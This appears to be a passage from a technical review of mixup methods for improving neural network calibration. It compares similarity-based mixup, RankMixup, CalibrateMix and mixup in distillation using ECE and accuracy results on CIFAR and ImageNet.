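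Even with such strong mixing, the network remained overconfident at every exit. At exit 4, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 46 points with standard training, 39 with temperature scaling and 22 with mixup. These gaps must refer only to the images that stopped there, because exit 4 is 72.6% accurate on the whole test set and confidence cannot exceed 100%. Temperature scaling may have helped so little because a temperature fitted on all images corrects the average, while the images that reach exit 4 are those on which three earlier classifiers were unsure.

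Mixup raises overall accuracy by 2.8 points, mostly through more accurate classifiers rather than better stopping. If every image went through to the last exit, the standard network would be 74.3% accurate and the mixup network 76.3%, which accounts for about 2 of the 2.8 points. Stopping early lowered the standard network's accuracy by 0.6 points and did not lower the mixup network's, but the mixup network also sent almost five times as many images to the last exit, which takes the most computation.

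A fairer test would give both networks the same computing budget and let each use its own thresholds. Average confidence would then matter much less, because a higher threshold can offset overconfidence, and the result would depend mainly on how well each exit ranks its images. The paper does compare networks at equal budgets, and the full ADC-RANet is about 3 points more accurate than the original design on ImageNet at a low budget. But it also adds an attention mechanism and trains each exit to imitate the next one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixup.

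## Choosing which images to mix and how strongly

Ordinary mixup pairs images at random, which can give a blend the wrong label. Suppose one class forms a ring of radius 1 and another forms a ring of radius 2 around it. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are both on the outer ring, so mixup labels every blend of them 100% "outer". But a 75/25 blend lands at (1, 0), on the inner ring. Researchers call this manifold intrusion, where a class's manifold is the region containing its real examples. A blend can also land between classes, where no label is clearly right.

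Ordinary mixup also uses the same α for every pair, however easy or ambiguous the images are. Class-adjusted mixup turns mixing on or off for whole classes. The methods below choose each image's partner, set the mixing strength for each pair, or replace the blended label.

### Mixing similar images more strongly

In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc argue that mixing two images is more likely to produce a wrong label when the images are far apart. They support this with a theorem that puts a lower limit on the chance of a wrong label, but the theorem does not hold as stated. Suppose three classes sit at 0, 10 and 20 on a line, and every point belongs to the nearest class. A blend of 70% of the point at 0 and 30% of the point at 10 lands at 3, so its main label, the class at 0, is right, but the theorem gives at least a 15% chance that it is wrong.

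Their experiments are better evidence, but the results differ by dataset. They trained ResNet-34 networks by mixing only the closest pairs of images in each batch, or only the most distant, and varied the share of pairs that could be mixed. Close pairs gave a lower ECE than the same share of distant pairs in all five comparisons on CIFAR-10, but in only two of five on CIFAR-100.

Mixing only close pairs also gives the network less variety, so the method keeps all pairs and changes how strongly it mixes them. It works like this:

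1. Pair the images in a batch at random, as usual.
2. Measure the squared distance between the network's internal features for the two images, and divide it by the batch average to get d.
3. Set α = exp(−(d − 1)/(2s²)) for that pair, where s controls how quickly mixing weakens with distance.
4. Draw λ from Beta(α, α), and blend the images and labels as usual.

With s = 0.25, the value used for most of the image experiments, the rule gives:

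| Squared distance, relative to average | α | Average weight of the dominant image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 1.4 | 0.04 | 97% |

This rule may help by softening labels less, as well as by avoiding wrong ones. It mixes images most strongly when the network places them close together, as a trained network usually does with images of the same class. Blending two such images leaves the label one-hot, and about one random pair in ten on CIFAR-10 shares a class. Since softened labels make mixup networks harder to rescale, this could improve calibration even if no blend ever matched a real image. The effect should be weaker on CIFAR-100, where only one pair in a hundred shares a class.

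The table shows results for ResNet-34, averaged over four runs, with ECE before and after temperature scaling. All figures are in percent.

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.7 | 3.7 → 0.8 | 73.5 | 13.0 → 2.5 |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 95.4 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 76.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 12.3 → 1.4 | 78.1 | 11.9 → 2.5 |
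| Similarity-based, s = 0.2 | 96.3 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 78.1 | 2.7 → 1.3 |
| Similarity-based, s = 0.4 | 96.4 | 3.0 → 0.5 | 78.9 | 7.6 → 1.4 |

Before scaling, lowering α to 0.1 gives about the same ECE as the similarity rule with s = 0.2. The rule is ahead by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. But it is more accurate, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. It roughly combines the accuracy of strong mixing with the ECE of weak mixing, which no single α in the study achieved.

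After temperature scaling, the rule with s = 0.4 has a lower ECE than standard training and every α tested. It improves on tuning α and fitting a temperature, but by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The Brier score after scaling is also lower than with α = 1, falling from 0.065 to 0.060 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.311 to 0.301 on CIFAR-100, though these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

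Bouniot and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, where they reduced all the α values by a factor of ten. With ResNet-50, ECE was 4.1% for standard training, 1.8% for ordinary mixup and 1.5% for the similarity rule. With a small Vision Transformer, the corresponding figures were 9.0%, 5.8% and 3.9%. The similarity rule was slightly less accurate than ordinary mixup in both cases. They did not report ImageNet results after temperature scaling, so these figures don't show whether the rule is worth using when a temperature can be fitted.

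### Ranking confidence by the amount of mixing

In *RankMixup* (2023), Noh, Park and colleagues keep the random pairs but stop relying on the blended labels. They reason that 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog may not be the right label for a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog. But the blend should be harder to classify than the original cat photograph, so the network should be less confident about it.

For each training image, the method makes several blends of different strengths. An extra loss term encourages the network to be more confident on the original than on its blends, and on a weak blend than on a strong one. For example, it should be more confident about the cat photograph than about a 90/10 blend, and more confident about that blend than about a 60/40 one. The term encourages only this order, so confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% satisfy it as well as 90%, 75% and 60%.

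Bouniot and colleagues reran this method with its published settings and compared it with their own on ResNet-101. They also tried a simplified version of the similarity rule, using α = 5 for pairs closer than average and α = 0.1 for the rest. The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling, with accuracy in brackets, all in percent.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
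| Standard training | 4.3 → 0.6 (94.0) | 14.3 → 1.8 (74.3) | 4.0 → 1.6 (65.7) |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 2.2 → 1.5 (94.8) | 5.8 → 2.6 (77.5) | 5.5 → 1.9 (67.8) |
| RankMixup | 2.9 → 0.7 (94.4) | 11.7 → 2.1 (77.3) | 13.9 → 1.5 (65.4) |
| Similarity-based | 2.2 → 0.5 (95.0) | 2.2 → 1.1 (78.2) | 3.0 → 1.1 (67.6) |
| Similarity-based, two fixed α | 1.3 → 0.7 (95.6) | 5.1 → 1.6 (79.4) | 1.9 → 1.5 (66.5) |

Before scaling, RankMixup had a higher ECE than ordinary mixup on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, it probably left the network overconfident. If the network had been underconfident, its average confidence on clean images would have been about 66%. On corrupted versions of the same images, its accuracy was 47% and its ECE 31%, which implies a confidence of about 78% if it was overconfident there. Confidence is unlikely to rise from 66% to 78% when images get worse. The Tiny-ImageNet figure is too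 noisy to interpret because its standard deviation between runs is 9.6 points.

After temperature scaling, RankMixup did better than ordinary mixup on all three datasets, as expected if replacing the blended labels makes a network easier to rescale. But standard training with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than RankMixup on both CIFAR datasets, and RankMixup's small lead on Tiny-ImageNet was within the variation between runs. RankMixup also took more than four times as long per epoch as ordinary mixup. These results call for some caution because they come from a rival method's paper and don't include a search over RankMixup's settings.

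The similarity rule has the lowest ECE after scaling in every column, but on CIFAR-10 its lead depends on how predictions are binned. When each bin holds the same number of predictions, standard training has an error of 0.6% after scaling, compared with 1.0% for the similarity rule. The version with two fixed values of α does better before scaling on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the exact formula may matter less than mixing distant pairs weakly.

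The rule's advantage was larger on corrupted images. Without temperature scaling, ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 21.8% for standard training, 14.3% for ordinary mixup and 6.9% for the similarity rule. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was 32.0%, 17.7% and 9.9%. Ordinary mixup used only α = 0.2, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of pairs from that of the overall mixing strength. Stronger mixing might have closed some of the gap.

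The main image comparison that Xie and colleagues reported in October 2026 included ordinary mixup and mixup inference in training, but not the similarity rule or RankMixup. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ordinary mixup had an ECE of 5.4% and their early-model method had 1.3%, at nearly the same accuracy. It remains unclear whether choosing pairs carefully would work better than preserving the uncertainty of an early model.

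### Pairing easy images with hard ones

The third approach is for semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training images have labels. Methods such as FixMatch and SoftMatch train the network on its own predicted labels for the rest, called pseudo-labels. Overconfidence is especially harmful here because wrong predictions can be used as if they were reliable labels. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was above 90%.

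*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs by how easily the network learns each image. As Park and Caragea did for text, it measures this by the average gap between the label's logit and the largest other logit, using pseudo-labels for unlabelled images, and splits each batch at the median into easy and hard images. It mixes each easy labelled image with a hard unlabelled one, and each hard labelled image with an easy unlabelled one. It picks the partner at random from the 5% of candidates that look least like the labelled image.

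Preferring dissimilar partners is the opposite of the similarity rule, which mixes dissimilar pairs as little as possible, so if both are right, they must be right for different reasons. In semi-supervised learning, wrong pseudo-labels are probably a bigger danger than collisions between blends and real images.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, and on the larger ImageNet and WebVision datasets. The table shows some of the results in percent, as ECE with accuracy in brackets.

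| Base method, dataset and labels per class | No mixup | Random mixup | CalibrateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10, 4 | 5.4 (92.7) | 5.3 (91.0) | 3.2 (92.9) |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100, 25 | 21.2 (70.1) | 14.8 (72.8) | 12.7 (71.7) |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100, 100 | 15.7 (77.1) | 8.7 (79.2) | 8.7 (77.7) |
| SoftMatch, STL-10, 4 | 13.2 (79.1) | 21.7 (71.3) | 12.4 (84.8) |

CalibrateMix had a lower ECE than random mixup in 26 of 30 comparisons on the four smaller datasets, and higher accuracy in 23. On CIFAR-100 with FixMatch, though, random mixup achieved most or all of the reduction in ECE and had better accuracy when each class had at least 25 labels.

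The experiment doesn't show that pairing easy with hard images causes the gain, because the random version also changes how often a pair includes a true label. It draws both images from the combined pool of labelled and unlabelled images. A training batch has seven unlabelled images for every labelled one, so about three quarters of random pairs would contain two pseudo-labels, whereas every CalibrateMix pair includes a true label. When Rahman and colleagues kept the easy–hard rule but also allowed pairs of two labelled or two unlabelled images, ECE on CIFAR-100 with SoftMatch and four labels per class rose from 23.1% to 30.6%. Having a true label in every pair therefore seems important. They did not test pairing labelled with unlabelled images regardless of difficulty, which would have isolated the effect of the easy–hard rule.

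Label smoothing sometimes reduced ECE much more than CalibrateMix did. On CIFAR-100 with SoftMatch and 25 labels per class, it reduced ECE from 19.6% to 7.9%, while CalibrateMix reached 13.9%. On CIFAR-10, where ECE was already low, the same smoothing raised it from 3.0% to 6.8%.

With all the labels available, CalibrateMix reduced ECE from 6.8% to 4.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 6.6% to 5.8% on ImageNet, but these experiments did not include random mixup. The paper reports no tuning of the mixing strength and no results after temperature scaling. A temperature would be hard to fit with four labels per class, which is 40 labelled images on CIFAR-10. Fitting it after training would also be too late to stop the network from learning from its own confident mistakes. The case for correcting confidence during training is therefore stronger when labels are scarce than in ordinary supervised learning.

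*SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts mixup to continual learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages and must not forget the old ones. It gives each class a fixed target direction in the network's feature space, with all the directions equally far apart. It blends images as usual, but instead of averaging labels, it blends the target directions along the surface of a sphere. A straight average of two targets would be too short. With ten classes, for example, the midpoint between two targets of length 1 has length 2/3. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy, but did not compare the method with ordinary mixup or temperature scaling, which they consider unsuited to their two-stage training.

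### Letting a larger network label the blends

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) give both networks the same blended image and train the student to match the teacher's output. On the CIFAR datasets, they use no blended labels to train the student. If a blend looks like a third class, the teacher's output can reflect that.

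The teacher had no training on blends, however, and its outputs on them are unreliable. If it responded linearly, its output on a 50/50 blend would be the average of its outputs on the two originals. In practice, its outputs differed greatly from the linear prediction, most of all for near-even blends. The students responded more linearly than their teachers, so they did not simply copy the teachers' outputs.

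Distillation divides both networks' logits by a temperature T during training, which, unlike temperature scaling, changes what the student learns. The table shows students with 2.6 million parameters trained on CIFAR-100, as ECE with accuracy in brackets, in percent:

| Teacher | No mixup, T = 2 | Mixup, T = 2 | Mixup, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 4.0 (82.8) | 2.0 (86.3) | 1.8 (85.4) |
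| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 (82.8) | 3.2 (85.8) | 1.6 (85.5) |
| ResNet152V2 | 6.1 (82.0) | 5.0 (84.1) | 3.7 (83.5) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3.1 (79.6) | 3.6 (81.1) | 6.7 (79.8) |

For the first three teachers, mixup lowered ECE at each of the fixed temperatures from 2 to 10, compared with distillation without mixup at T = 2, the only temperature at which the researchers ran that baseline. The paper's statement that mixup lowered ECE at every temperature is false for ConvNeXt-Tiny. That teacher and its student were both underconfident, and higher temperatures made the student's ECE worse by lowering its confidence further. Higher temperatures also lowered each student's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

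Medina and colleagues conclude that mixing, rather than soft labels alone, is the main cause of the better calibration, but their figures suggest the opposite. They report an ECE of 14.2% for a student without a teacher. Distillation without mixup reduced this to between 4.0% and 6.1% with the three stronger teachers, which is over 80% of the total improvement. The 14.2% figure is itself uncertain, because the paper lists the same accuracy, 81.05%, for a student trained with mixup but no teacher. It reports an ECE of 4.8% for that student, but with that accuracy and an average confidence of 91.2%, the ECE must have been at least 10%.

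Mixup improves accuracy much more clearly, by 1.5 to 3.5 points over distillation alone, and this gain also explains its effect on ECE. With the three stronger teachers, mixup raised the student's average confidence by about 1 point at T = 2, but raised accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. The students became less overconfident because they made fewer mistakes, not because mixing lowered their confidence. The researchers did not fit a temperature to any student after training, although the remaining calibration errors were mostly in one direction, which a single temperature corrects best.
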